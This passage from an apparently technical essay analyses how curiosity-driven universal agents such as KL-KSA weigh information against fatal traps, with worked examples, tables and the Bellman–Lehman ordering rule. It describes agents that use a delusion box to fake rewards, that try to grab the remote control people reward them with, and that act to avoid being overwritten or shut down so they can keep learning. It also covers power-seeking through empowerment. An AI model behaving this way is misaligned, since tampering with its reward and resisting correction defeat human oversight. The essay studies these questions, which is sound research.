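Suppose the corridor contains a fair coin, which gives Shannon-KSA 1 bit per step, and the room behind the door contains a screen of static, which gives it 8. The agent can't return once it enters the room. Over 1,000 steps, Shannon-KSA expects about 1,000 bits if it stays and 8,000 if it goes in. Staying is the better choice only if the risk of dying in the doorway exceeds seven in eight. If KL-KSA already understands both the coin and the static, it has no reason to go in, even when the doorway is safe.

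Some fatal states are full of noise. For example, a fall might destroy a robot's motors but leave its camera pointing at static. This is fatal in the sense used here, because the robot's actions no longer affect what it observes. Shannon-KSA loses nothing, since watching static requires no actions. If the static is the highest-entropy noise it can reach, Shannon-KSA will jump even though it knows what the fall will do.

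An entropy-seeker can also appear to act wisely because of where the noise is. In the maze with one dispenser, the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, so the entropy-seekers collected reward by seeking noise. Both entropy-seekers collected more reward on average than a Bayes-optimal reward-maximiser with the same prior, discounting and planner, although Aslanides had expected the reward-maximiser's score to be an upper limit for the others. Giving the reward-maximiser more than three times as many simulated futures produced a similar result, and Aslanides did not explain the discrepancy. An ideal reward-maximiser could not do worse on average under its own prior, so something in the approximation presumably went wrong.

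### One percept in ten

Death can be random too, and the agent that handles noise correctly then runs the greater risk. If semimeasure loss is interpreted as death, Leike and Hutter's example with two equally likely environments becomes a choice between two risks of dying. The agent survives action α with probability 0.1 and, if it does, learns which environment it is in. It survives action β with probability 0.5 but learns nothing.

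The entropy formula scores β higher because, according to Leike and Hutter, the agent wrongly counts the chance of an ending as knowledge. They do not list the information gains, but these follow from the definition. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Under α, it removes that bit one time in ten, so the expected gain is 0.1 bits. Even if the agent could observe silence, it would learn nothing from it, because both environments fall silent equally often. Under β, the expected gain is zero.

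| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Entropy value without normalisation | 0.432 | 0.5 |
| Entropy value with normalisation | 1 | 0 |
| Information value | 0.1 | 0 |

With a horizon of one step, KL-KSA takes α, even though this kills the agent nine times in ten. This is the correct choice for an agent that seeks information and counts nothing beyond the next percept, since it places no value on surviving past that percept. It would still take α if the percept arrived only one time in a million, because the expected gain would be a millionth of a bit, which is more than zero.

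Shannon-KSA, using the unnormalised mixture, takes β and is five times as likely to survive. If a third action always returned the same percept and never killed the agent, its entropy value would be zero, and the agent would still prefer β, which has an even chance of killing it. Its choice of β is therefore not caution. For an action with only one possible percept, the formula gives −p log₂ p, where p is the chance that the percept arrives. This value is highest when p is about 0.37, so among such actions the agent most prefers one that kills it about 63 per cent of the time.

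Normalisation makes Shannon-KSA take α as well, but only by leaving the danger out of the calculation. The action would still be worth a full bit if its two percepts had probabilities of one in a million each. The normalised Shannon-KSA therefore expects to learn the answer for certain, whereas KL-KSA expects a tenth of a bit because it counts the nine cases in ten in which it learns nothing.

The difference matters when there is a safer experiment. For example, an agent might face four equally likely worlds and have two actions. Action α identifies the true world with probability 0.1 and otherwise kills the agent, while the other action safely narrows the four worlds to two. KL-KSA values α at 0.2 bits and the safe action at 1 bit, so it takes the safe action. The normalised Shannon-KSA also values the safe action at 1 bit, but it values α at 2 bits and takes α.

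Representing death explicitly, as a percept that repeats forever, makes Shannon-KSA's predictions include the danger again, but it also makes death a source of noise. In the two-environment example, the entropy value of α becomes 0.569 bits and that of β exactly 1 bit. Shannon-KSA values surprise, so it values an even chance of dying as much as a fair coin flip, even though β still teaches it nothing about which environment it is in.

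### With more than one step to live

A longer horizon does not by itself fix KL-KSA's behavior in Leike and Hutter's example, where the agent takes α at once however far ahead it looks. There is only 1 bit to learn, and only α can reveal it, with probability 0.1 whenever the agent takes it. Taking β first would cut the expected gain from 0.1 to 0.05 bits, because half the time the agent would not survive to take α.

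A longer horizon makes a difference when the agent has something else to learn. Suppose it can safely collect another 20 bits, one per step. If it takes α first, it expects 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 bits in total. If it takes α last, it expects 20.1. An undiscounted KL-KSA with at least 21 steps ahead of it therefore leaves α until the end, and then takes it. The normalised Shannon-KSA expects all 21 bits in either order, because it assigns no probability to an ending at any step, so it has no reason to wait however long its horizon is.

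If Shannon-KSA does represent death explicitly, the risks it prefers depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it knows its world completely and has no other source of noise. If it has an even chance of dying at every step, it can expect 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 bits in total. If the risk is 1 per cent per step, each step yields only 0.081 bits, but the agent lasts 100 steps on average and collects about 8.1 bits. When it looks far enough ahead, it prefers the smaller risk, which makes the time of its death harder to predict. A harmless fair coin flipped at every step would be better still, because it yields 1 bit per step until the horizon.

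With more than one step, the agent's designer also has to decide whether information counts if the agent does not survive to the horizon. Leike shows how much this decision can matter for reward. In one example, the first action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the second gives a tiny reward and lets the environment continue forever with no further reward. An agent that counts every reward takes the first action. Hutter's original definition of value, extended to environments that may end, counts only rewards in histories that continue, so an agent using it takes the second. Leike prefers to count every reward, partly because values that depend on surviving forever are harder to compute.

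The same choice arises for knowledge. Suppose an action is certain to reveal which of two worlds is true, and the environment then ends. KL-KSA, which adds up its gains step by step, values the action at 1 bit and will take it if it expects to learn less than that by surviving. If only information in surviving histories counted, the action would have no value.

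## Does the agent avoid states it believes are fatal?

Orseau and colleagues, who invented KL-KSA, say that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Orseau repeats the result in a talk summary in *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Hutter and Orseau, 2013), the report of a research workshop. The agent has no instinct for self-preservation and avoids traps because of how it values information.

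### Nothing to learn at the bottom of a pit

Suppose the agent is certain that if it jumps into a pit, it will see only unchanging black and never get out. It does not know which of four equally likely worlds it is in, but the pit is the same in all four. Every percept after the jump therefore has an expected information gain of zero, and so does any plan that begins with the jump. If another action would reveal which world the agent is in, that action has an expected gain of 2 bits, and the agent takes it.

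Martin and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a reward-maximiser that knows its true environment. An action that leads to certain death has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative and another action has a nonzero value, that action has a higher value, so the agent does not take the fatal one. The same proof works for KL-KSA because expected information gain is never negative. The agent must be certain that the action leads straight to a state with nothing to learn, and it must still be able to learn something elsewhere.

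The proof fails for Square-KSA if death means that percepts stop. Its utility, −ξ(e), is negative for every percept and nothing is added after percepts stop, so certain death scores zero, which is higher than any score it can get by surviving. If death is instead a percept that repeats forever, each repetition scores −1, the lowest possible score. Square-KSA therefore prefers death under the first definition and avoids it under the second, although the two definitions are equivalent for a reward-maximiser. Adding 1 to its utility removes this conflict.

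In the interview with MIRI, Orseau warns against confusing knowledge-seeking with learning to predict all possible futures. An agent with the prediction goal might jump into the pit, since its observations there would be the same whatever it did, so it would predict them perfectly from then on. Orseau says the knowledge-seeking agent gives such actions no value. In the example, the jump leaves KL-KSA with the same 2 bits of uncertainty about the four worlds and no way to remove them.

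An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction has a reason to jump into the pit. If it always predicts the most probable percept, each mistake rules out worlds that held at least half of the remaining probability, so with four equally likely worlds it makes at most two mistakes. Over 100 steps, it scores at least 98 points if it explores and 100 if it jumps.

KL-KSA stays out of the pit because it compares the pit with the alternatives before acting. Its learning guarantee alone would not prevent the jump, since from the bottom of the pit the agent would correctly predict the results of every action still open to it.

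### Traps it would enter knowingly

KL-KSA avoids the pit because there is nothing to learn there, so it won't necessarily avoid a trap where there is plenty to learn. Suppose it can learn 5 more bits in the corridor and 500 in a library behind a one-way door. It will go through the door, first collecting the 5 bits if it has time. The inventors' claim that it avoids traps can therefore apply only to traps that offer less to learn than the world outside them.

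The agent would even accept some fatal states. For example, suppose a chair locks its occupant in place forever, facing a telescope, and the agent would learn 300 bits from the telescope's pictures. If it could learn only 200 bits by walking around, it would sit down, although it knows that none of its later actions would affect what it observes.

An agent with nothing left to learn also has no reason to avoid the pit, because every action, including the fatal one, is then worth zero to it. The versions of KL-KSA in the AIXIjs mazes choose at random when this happens. If one of five available moves always led into a pit, an agent choosing at random would have about an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten steps. A universal agent never reaches this point, because it always gives some weight to worlds that might still surprise it, but its choice between a fatal action and a safe one may come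 to depend on differences of a tiny fraction of a bit in expected information.

### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau argued in 2011 that an earlier knowledge-seeking agent tries to survive so that it can keep learning. They compared four agents in two setups. In the first, each agent had a delusion box, which let it rewrite its own observations. In the second, the environment could also overwrite the agent's program.

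| Agent | Utility | With the delusion box | When it can also die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives, from 0 to 1 | Sets its reward to 1 | Acts like an agent that only wants to survive |
| Goal-seeking | 1, once, when its observations show success | Fakes success if that is quicker | Looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Tries to survive, but cannot see the world while it uses the box |
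| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more environments it has ruled out | Does not use the box constantly | Tries to survive so that it can learn |

The goal-seeker needs very little evidence that it has a box before it will use it. Its horizon halves the value of success with each step of delay. If three faked observations would satisfy its goal and reaching the goal honestly takes ten actions, it will use the box once the probability of having one exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. The prediction-seeker waits until worlds with a box hold more than half the remaining weight. It then stops looking for the true world among them, because finding it would require making more mistakes.

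Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour to drug use, except that this agent can still reason and receive information from the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker blind themselves because they have to replace their observations with invented ones. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind. For example, Orseau writes in the Dagstuhl report that a robot people reward and punish by remote control "should by all means try to get hold of this remote control".

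The agents have nothing to lose when there is only the box. Once the environment can overwrite programs, each agent has to predict which program will be running at every later step and what that program will do, then score the result with its current utility function. Being overwritten is therefore bad for an agent only to the extent that the new program would produce a lower score.

To show how this affects the reward-seeker, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at each step if its original program is still running and 0 otherwise. They then consider a case with only two possible programs, the original and a simpleton that makes the box output 0. The original program can set its reward to 1 at every step, and the simpleton always gets 0. Both agents then get utility at the same steps, so the same plan is best for both.

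An agent whose only goal is to survive can stop exploring. Suppose an action deletes the survival agent's program for one step, and the environment then restores it. Once the agent believes this is likely enough to happen again, it never repeats the action, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless or even useful for survival.

The knowledge-seeker differs because survival alone brings it no utility. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler, related agent, the surprise-seeker, which gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent whose program has changed receives only a predictable 0. To be surprised, the surprise-seeker must therefore keep its program unchanged and also encounter observations it cannot predict. The knowledge-seeker likewise has to stay alive and keep investigating, though Ring and Orseau add that the threat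 of death makes it "somewhat more timorous".

An example calculated from the definitions shows roughly how timid an undiscounted agent that adds up its information would be. Suppose it has 100 steps left and can safely learn 1 bit at each. One experiment would teach it 5 bits in a single step but might destroy its program. An agent that could not die would always run the experiment for the extra 4 bits, but this one could lose the 99 bits it would have learned afterwards, so it refuses if the risk is above 4 per cent. With only 10 steps left, it would accept any risk below 44 per cent. Ring and Orseau's own agent always looks the same number of steps ahead, so it does not become more willing to take risks in this way as it ages.

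Ring and Orseau argue for most of this rather than prove it, and their argument about the knowledge-seeker has gaps. It concerns an agent that already knows its true environment, and it substitutes the surprise-seeker for the knowledge-seeker. It also depends heavily on the assumption about the predictable 0. If the simpleton stood beside a busy road, its observations might keep ruling out environments almost as fast as before, and the knowledge-seeker would lose little from the change of program.

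Their knowledge-seeker is also related to Square-KSA and shares its tendency to seek out noise. But its reason to survive also applies to KL-KSA, because a dead agent that receives one unchanging percept learns nothing, and so by dying the agent loses everything it could still have learned.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents they compare that behaves as its designers intended. Their comparison uses only that criterion and leaves out what a knowledge-seeker might do to others for the sake of an experiment.

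### Curiosity and control

If an agent needs to survive in order to learn, it may need other kinds of control too. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity leads universal agents to seek power and keep their options open. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of actions can carry about what happens next. It is 2 bits if four actions lead to four distinguishable results, and zero if they all lead to the same one. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore avoid states in which its actions have no effect, even if it could still learn there, as in the chair in front of the telescope.

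Hayashi and Takahashi treat this drive as a form of curiosity, but it differs from KL-KSA's. A control room with 1,000 buttons, each with a different effect that the agent knows exactly, gives the agent about 10 bits of empowerment. The room has no value to KL-KSA, which would leave it for a cupboard with unknown contents.

Their formal result also concerns a different agent, a reward-maximiser called Self-AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. The version they study has a penalty for the difference between the policy it predicts for itself and the best policy. They show that the same penalty appears in an approximation to empowerment and shrinks to zero as the agent learns, making the approximation exact. But a better approximation of empowerment does not increase empowerment itself, so this is weak support for the idea that the agent moves to states where it has more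 control. The paper reports no experiments.

A weaker claim does hold for KL-KSA. Suppose the agent can carry out in state A every plan it could carry out in state B, with the same results, plus some others. Then its best plan in A is worth at least as much as its best plan in B. Keeping its options open therefore never leaves the agent worse off by its own measure, although the extra options add value only if it would learn more from one of them. The pit is the extreme case, because every plan there is worth zero.

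### An anvil on the computer

In all these arguments, the agent already believes that the pit is fatal, but it has to get that belief from somewhere. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI as starting with essentially no knowledge of our world. Hutter lists as open questions whether curiosity might kill AIXI, and whether an agent can learn self-preservation or must have at least part of it from the start. Hutter suggests that the answers to many such questions depend on the agent's upbringing.

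An agent can learn that a fall is fatal without falling. Suppose it controls a robot and has watched fifty similar robots walk off a ledge and never move again. In some of the worlds it considers, the same law applies to every robot, while in others its own robot is an exception. If the program describing a world needs ten more bits to include the exception, the second kind of world starts with about a thousandth of the weight of the first. The fifty falls do not change this ratio, since they are equally likely in both kinds of world. The agent is therefore about 99.9 per cent sure that walking off the ledge would wreck its own robot too.

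The agent has a harder time learning that its mind can break. Like AIXI, KL-KSA is a dualist agent, which means it models itself as outside its environment. This raises the anvil problem, the worry that such an agent might drop an anvil on its own head because its model of the world does not include the machinery it thinks with.

In the MIRI interview, Orseau replies that even a dualist agent can predict its death in one sense. Its sensors and limbs belong to the environment, so it can foresee that a falling anvil will destroy them, leaving it unable to receive information or act. That prediction is enough for KL-KSA to assign no value to being hit by the anvil. The reply depends on the brain remaining safe. Orseau says that the usual framework is fairly safe to use as long as one treats the skull and brain as unbreakable, unageing and immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields.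 If any of these assumptions fails, the agent may come to compute its actions differently than it expects.

Suppose the robot is upstairs and the computer that runs its program is in the cellar. Dropping an anvil on the robot would black out its camera, which the agent can predict from what it has seen happen to other robots, but dropping one on the computer would leave the camera working. The universal class contains worlds in which the percepts freeze when the computer breaks, so the agent can represent that result. But when it watched other machines break, it saw only that they stopped moving, not what happened to their percepts. If most of its weight is on worlds in which the computer is just another object in the cellar, then to the agent, smashing it open is an experiment with an unknown result and no special danger.

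Orseau adds that artificial agents are more vulnerable here than people are, because source code is easier to tamper with than a brain. An environment that can write to the agent's memory is also dangerous, because the agent would generally have difficulty noticing the change.

One remedy is to give the agent a model in which its actions follow the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct version, joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts with a single universal mixture. They prove that this mixture can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept repeats the last action. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself. With Solomonoff normalisation, the mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts.

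They think more highly of reflective AIXI. It considers worlds containing machines with access to a special oracle. This makes the agent no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can model its own behaviour. However, these agents maximise reward, and it is still an open question how a knowledge-seeker with such a model would value the destruction of its own computer.

### Confidence that grows with survival

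Even a correct belief in danger may weaken the longer the agent survives. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with a safe version of it, which they obtain by Solomonoff normalisation. If the risky environment has a chance L of killing the agent at some step, the safe version makes each possible percept at that step 1/(1 − L) times as likely. By Bayes' rule, each time the agent survives such a step, the weight of the risky environment relative to the safe one is multiplied by 1 − L. Nothing can reverse this shift, because only the agent's death would favour the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that.

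Suppose an agent considers only two worlds, equally likely at first. In one, each new door has a 10 per cent chance of killing whoever opens it. In the other, every door is safe.

| Doors survived | Belief in the dangerous world | Estimated risk of the next door | Chance of surviving this long in the dangerous world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
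| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the agent is in the dangerous world, the risk of the next door is still 10 per cent after fifty doors, but the agent has not reasoned badly. If a thousand such agents started out, half of them in each world, about 561 would survive twenty doors, and only 61 of those would be in the dangerous world, which gives the 10.8 per cent in the table. The survivors' confidence is right on average, but the 61 have no way to discover that they are in the dangerous world.

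Martin and colleagues prove that if an agent with the Solomonoff prior goes on living, its estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero, even when the environment is risky. The theorem assumes a computable environment and holds for any sequence of actions, so it doesn't depend on the agent's utility and should also apply to a knowledge-seeker with the same beliefs. If curiosity leads a knowledge-seeker to try more possibly fatal actions than a reward-maximiser would, its estimate will fall sooner, provided it survives.

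The theorem relies on interpreting semimeasure loss as a chance of death, an interpretation that Wyeth and Hutter dispute. They prove that the usual value of a stream of rewards is the same if the loss represents ignorance instead, so the choice of interpretation makes no difference for AIXI. For utilities in general, the two interpretations can give different values. Under the ignorance interpretation, the theorem shows only that the agent's models eventually leave almost no probability unassigned, which implies nothing about survival. The example of the doors does not depend on this dispute, because the danger is an explicit feature of one of its two worlds.

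The belief weakens because the agent survives the same kind of risk many times. Martin and colleagues also describe an environment with a cliff, in which one action is always safe and the other always fatal. AIXI never jumps, so its history contains only the safe action and its percept. A world with a harmless cliff would have produced the same history, so the relative weight of the two worlds never changes. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". A knowledge-seeker that is almost certain the cliff is fatal will likewise remain almost certain, however long it stays at the top. If it instead considers a fatal cliff and a harmless one equally likely, that will not change either, and once it has learned everything else, the cliff may be the only thing it is still curious about.

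## Why does it enter states that may be fatal?

If KL-KSA is certain that a pit is fatal, it has no reason to jump in, because it would learn nothing. If it is only 90 per cent certain, jumping would test whether the pit is fatal, and the agent values that information. Whether and when it jumps depends on how much else it could learn by staying alive. The door examples that follow are illustrations calculated from the definitions, not published results.

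### Ten bits in the corridor

Suppose the agent is again in the corridor, facing the door it has never opened. It assigns probability p to the door being fatal, in which case it would see unchanging black forever after going through. If the door is safe, the agent can learn K bits behind it and then come back. Another N bits, unrelated to the door, remain to be learned in the corridor. The agent does not discount and has enough time to learn everything available to it. To simplify the calculation, suppose also that the first percept behind the door reveals whether the door was fatal.

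Opening the door then answers a yes-or-no question, whose entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.9, this is 0.469 bits. Nine times in ten the agent gets the answer it expected, worth 0.152 bits, and one time in ten it gets a surprise worth 3.32 bits. Its plans have these values:

Open the door now: h(p) + (1 − p)(N + K)

Open it last: N + h(p) + (1 − p)K

Never open it: N

With p = 0.9, K = 3 and N = 10, opening the door now is worth 1.77 bits, opening it last is worth 10.77, and never opening it is worth 10. The agent therefore studies the corridor first and then opens the door, even though this will probably kill it.

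It postpones the door because death costs it only the information it could still have collected. That cost shrinks as the agent learns:

| Bits left in the corridor | Open now | Open last | Never open | Cost of opening now instead of last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.77 | 10.77 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 5.77 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.77 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |

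The last column is p times the bits left in the corridor, so it does not depend on K. The agent would finish exploring the corridor before opening the door even if there were a million bits behind it.

No plan is better than opening the door last. KL-KSA cannot expect to gain more information than the entropy of its beliefs, which starts at N + h(p) + (1 − p)K bits. It expects to gain all of that if it opens the door last, but 0.77 bits less if it never opens the door.

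A more dangerous door is worth less, but only certainty brings its value down to zero. With K = 3, the values are:

| Chance that the door is fatal | Expected bits from opening it last |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.17 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.77 |
| 99% | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 0.014 |
| 99.9999% | 0.000024 |
| 100% | 0 |

In the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough up would make it possible to fly. The child thought this unlikely and never tried it, but was bothered by having no way to find out. KL-KSA would have the same incentive to find out, and once it had answered every other question, it would have no reason left not to jump.

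### Nothing to lose

None of the three formulas includes the bits the agent has already learned, so it makes no difference whether it has learned ten or ten billion. An explorer might turn back from a dangerous pass to get their notes and maps home, but KL-KSA does not value knowledge for its later use. It counts each bit when it gains it, and dying later does not reduce the total.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker, which does not add up its gains, is just as indifferent to death. If death means an unchanging percept, the environments the agent ruled out before dying are still ruled out at the date when its knowledge is assessed.

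A designer could change this by making the agent value everything it has learned since its first step, but only if it is still alive at its horizon. If it opens the door last, it keeps this total only if the door is safe, which has a probability of one in ten. It would then have 10 bits from the corridor, 3.32 from finding the door safe and 3 from the room, so the plan is worth 0.1 × 16.32 = 1.63 bits. Never opening the door is worth 10 bits, so the agent leaves it shut. It would open the door only if it had less than about 0.7 bits to lose, so it grows more careful as it learns, whereas KL-KSA grows less careful.

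### Two gold mines

The policy of leaving dangerous projects until last is a special case of a rule from the early years of dynamic programming, the mathematics of making decisions in sequence. Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, describe an owner of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, who has one mining machine. Each time the owner uses the machine in a mine, it either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold left there or breaks beyond repair and extracts nothing. The owner wants to extract as much gold as possible before the machine breaks.

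Bellman and Lehman prove that the owner should always choose the mine with the higher value of

expected yield ÷ probability of losing the machine

Suppose Anaconda holds 100 ounces of gold, and each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of extracting a tenth of what is there. The expected yield is 9 ounces, and dividing it by the 0.1 chance of failure gives a ratio of 90. Bonanza holds 400 ounces, but an attempt to extract a tenth has only a 60 per cent chance of success. The expected yield is 24 ounces and the ratio is 24/0.4 = 60, so the owner starts with Anaconda, although Bonanza has the higher expected yield per attempt. After four successes Anaconda's ratio has fallen to about 59, and the owner switches to Bonanza.

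The same rule applies to doors. If g is the expected information from opening a door, including what is behind it, then opening door A and then door B is worth g(A) + (1 − p(A)) g(B), because the agent survives A to open B with probability 1 − p(A). Comparing this with the opposite order shows that A should come first if g(A)/p(A) is greater than g(B)/p(B). A safe project has p = 0, which makes its ratio infinite, so it comes before every dangerous one.

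Suppose the agent has finished with the corridor and has three doors left. The first has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal and nothing behind it, so it offers 0.469 bits and has a ratio of 4.7. The second has a 50 per cent chance of being fatal and 2 bits behind it, so it offers 2 bits and has a ratio of 4. The third is the original door, with a ratio of 0.85. The agent starts with the first door, although the second offers about four times as much information. If it survives, it opens the second and then the third. It has a 4.5 per cent chance of surviving all three.

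The rule determines the order in which the agent takes its risks but gives it no reason to skip any of them. Bellman and Lehman also warn that their result does not hold for every version of the problem. It can fail for the doors if time is short or the agent discounts the future.

The ratio falls as the owner takes gold out of a mine, so the best plan may be to alternate between the two mines. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau suggests that KL-KSA would similarly not concentrate on one source of information for too long, and might explore elsewhere before coming back to it.

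### When there isn't time for both

The agent can postpone opening the door without losing information only because it has time to explore everything. Suppose its horizon lets it either study the corridor or open the door and study the room, but not both. Staying in the corridor is worth N, and opening the door is worth h(p) + (1 − p)K. With the original numbers, these are worth 10 bits and 0.77 bits, so the agent never opens the door. If the room held 100 bits, opening the door would be worth 10.47 bits, and the agent would take a 90 per cent risk of death straight away, whereas with time for both it would finish the corridor first.

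An agent with a fixed last step disregards the risk of death on that step, because it has no later steps in which to learn. Opening the door then brings only 0.469 bits, so the door never becomes the better choice if the corridor yields 1 bit per step until the end. But if the corridor's yield drops below 0.469 bits, the agent opens the door on its last step.

With discounting, the agent also loses value by waiting. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the corridor yields its 10 bits one per step. The room, if the agent reaches it, also yields 1 bit per step. Opening the door last is worth 6.76 bits, never opening it is worth 6.51, and opening it now is worth 1.14. The agent still opens the door last, but this adds only a quarter of a bit, because discounting has removed most of the door's value by then.

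Suppose the corridor's 10 bits come from one long experiment, which takes 30 steps and delivers all its results at the end. Those 10 bits are worth only 0.47 bits today. Finishing the experiment before opening the door is worth 0.50 bits in total, while opening the door first is worth 0.74, so the agent opens the door immediately. It will probably never see the results, although the risk and the amount of information are the same as before.

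Discounting also limits how much an agent can lose by dying. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless supply of information at 1 bit per step is worth 100 bits. More generally, Leike proves that when rewards are between 0 and 1, everything from step m onward contributes at most Γₘ/Γₜ to the value at step t.

If the corridor supplies information at a constant rate forever, a discounting agent opens the door either at once or never, because it faces the same choice at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the original door, the agent never opens it if the corridor supplies more than about 0.0084 bits per step, or one bit every 118 steps.

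### Always tomorrow

Opening the door last assumes that the agent will eventually learn everything it can from the corridor, but a universal agent may always have a little more to learn there. If an agent with an endless life and no discounting expects half a bit of information from its next step in the corridor, a quarter from the one after and so on, it can improve any plan to open the door by waiting one more step, so there is no best plan. Leike avoids this problem by giving knowledge-seeking agents a finite horizon, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

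However, a finite horizon that moves along with the agent can bring the problem back. Suppose the agent always looks 100 steps ahead and counts them all equally. Its best plan is to study the corridor for most of that time and open the door just early enough to explore the room. One step later the horizon has moved, so the best plan is again to open the door near the end. As long as there is anything left to learn in the corridor, the agent keeps planning to open the door later and never opens it. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker has the same weakness.

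*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* describes Inq, a reward-maximiser that sometimes goes on "expeditions" to gather information. At each step, Inq may begin a new expedition or take the next action of one it could have started earlier. This gives it some chance of completing every expedition, even a long one.

Geometric discounting prevents the endless delay in a different way. Leike notes that the discounting in the thesis is consistent over time, so an agent that reaches a situation it planned for still wants to do what it planned. If the prior also has finite entropy, the value of the agent's best plan must shrink to zero, as in the earlier argument for KL-KSA's learning guarantee. But opening the door at once is worth at least 0.469 bits for as long as the agent remains 90 per cent sure that it is fatal, so the agent must eventually open it unless something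 else settles the question first.

The universal prior has infinite entropy, so this argument does not apply to it. The Inq paper keeps the entropy finite by using the weights 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), for some small positive ε, which penalise complicated worlds slightly more than the universal prior does.

Infinite entropy matters most to an agent whose horizon grows quickly. Suppose the agent is waiting for the single flash of light from the earlier example. At step one thousand it looks ahead to step one million, and at step one million it looks ahead to step one trillion. Both stretches contribute about the same entropy, so the agent expects to learn about as much from watching each time. It can therefore postpone the door forever, even if the light never flashes. An agent with geometric discounting gives distant flashes little weight. After a long wait, it expects to learn almost nothing from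 the next few hundred steps of watching, so it turns to the door.

### A death without a percept

In the door example, a dying agent learns that it was right about the door. If percepts stop at death, it doesn't learn even that. Only the surprise in the safe case remains, and h(p) becomes

(1 − p) log₂ [1/(1 − p)]

For p = 0.9, this is 0.332 bits instead of 0.469. Opening the door last is then worth 10.63 bits and opening it immediately is worth 1.63, so the agent still opens it last.

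The equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved for reward-maximisers does not hold for KL-KSA, because the first percept at death carries information. This percept adds p log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the door is fatal. The amount is greatest, at 0.53 bits, when p is about 37 per cent.

The choice between the two measures of information gain now also matters, because their averages can differ when percepts can stop. The formula above uses the divergence, as Leike does in defining the information-seeking value. An agent that survives the door and explores the room removes 0.77 bits of uncertainty by the entropy measure, but this happens only one time in ten, so opening the door last adds 0.077 bits on average, compared with 0.63 by the divergence. Both gains are positive, so with enough time the agent opens the door under either measure. An agent using the entropy measure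 might leave it shut if opening it took time away from anything else.

### A window in the door

Now suppose the door has a window through which the agent can see whether the room is fatal. Looking is worth 0.469 bits and carries no risk. If the room is safe, the agent goes in for its 3 bits. If the room is fatal, going in would teach the agent nothing more, so it no longer has a reason to open the door.

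The window does not raise the agent's expected total, which is still 10.77 bits. An agent that has learned all it can from the corridor gets the same 0.77 bits whether it looks first or walks straight in, so it is indifferent between a safe test and one that will kill it nine times in ten. It prefers the window only if it still has something to learn elsewhere, because walking in would risk losing that information.

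A discounting agent may even prefer to skip the window, since looking first delays exploring the room by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay lowers its discounted information gain by about 0.024 bits. The agent would enter without looking if it could learn less than about 0.03 bits elsewhere.

If the window is dirty, the agent can look through it and still be unsure whether the door is fatal. Suppose the window shows the room correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the agent can look only once. If the room looks fatal, the probability that the door is fatal rises from 90 to 98.8 per cent. Opening the door is still worth 0.13 bits, so the agent will do it once there is nothing better to do. If the room looks safe, the probability falls to 50 per cent and opening the door becomes worth 2.5 bits.

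### Does this contradict the inventors?

Orseau and colleagues say that KL-KSA avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. This matches the agent's behaviour as long as it can expect to learn more elsewhere. With 10 bits left to learn in the corridor, it avoids a door that is 90 per cent likely to be fatal, and it learns nothing by entering a door that is certain to be fatal.

The claim cannot mean that the agent never risks a trap, because that would conflict with another result in the same paper, that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. An agent that never opened the door and stayed 90 per cent sure forever would not have learned to predict what happens when it opens the door. To learn that, it has to go through or find the answer some other way. Orseau originally wanted such an agent to explore its world entirely, which it would not do if it left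 a door unopened.

The claim therefore makes most sense for traps that the agent has already recognised. The agent may have to enter a trap to get the evidence it needs to recognise it.

Published proofs cover parts of this argument. Orseau and colleagues proved the learning guarantee, Lattimore proved that a prior with finite entropy keeps the total information finite, and Bellman and Lehman proved the ordering rule for gold. Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about agents whose exploration ends in destruction or incapacity, but those agents maximise reward. The figures for the door, and how they change with the horizon, the window and the form of death, are only illustrations.

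They also leave out much of what a universal agent would consider. In the example, nothing in the corridor gives evidence about the door. A universal agent would look for connections everywhere and would revise its estimate of p after almost every observation. It might learn about doors from hinges, draughts or the fate of other robots. That gives it more chances to settle the question safely, but the corridor may not contain the evidence it needs.

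### Blowing up a reef

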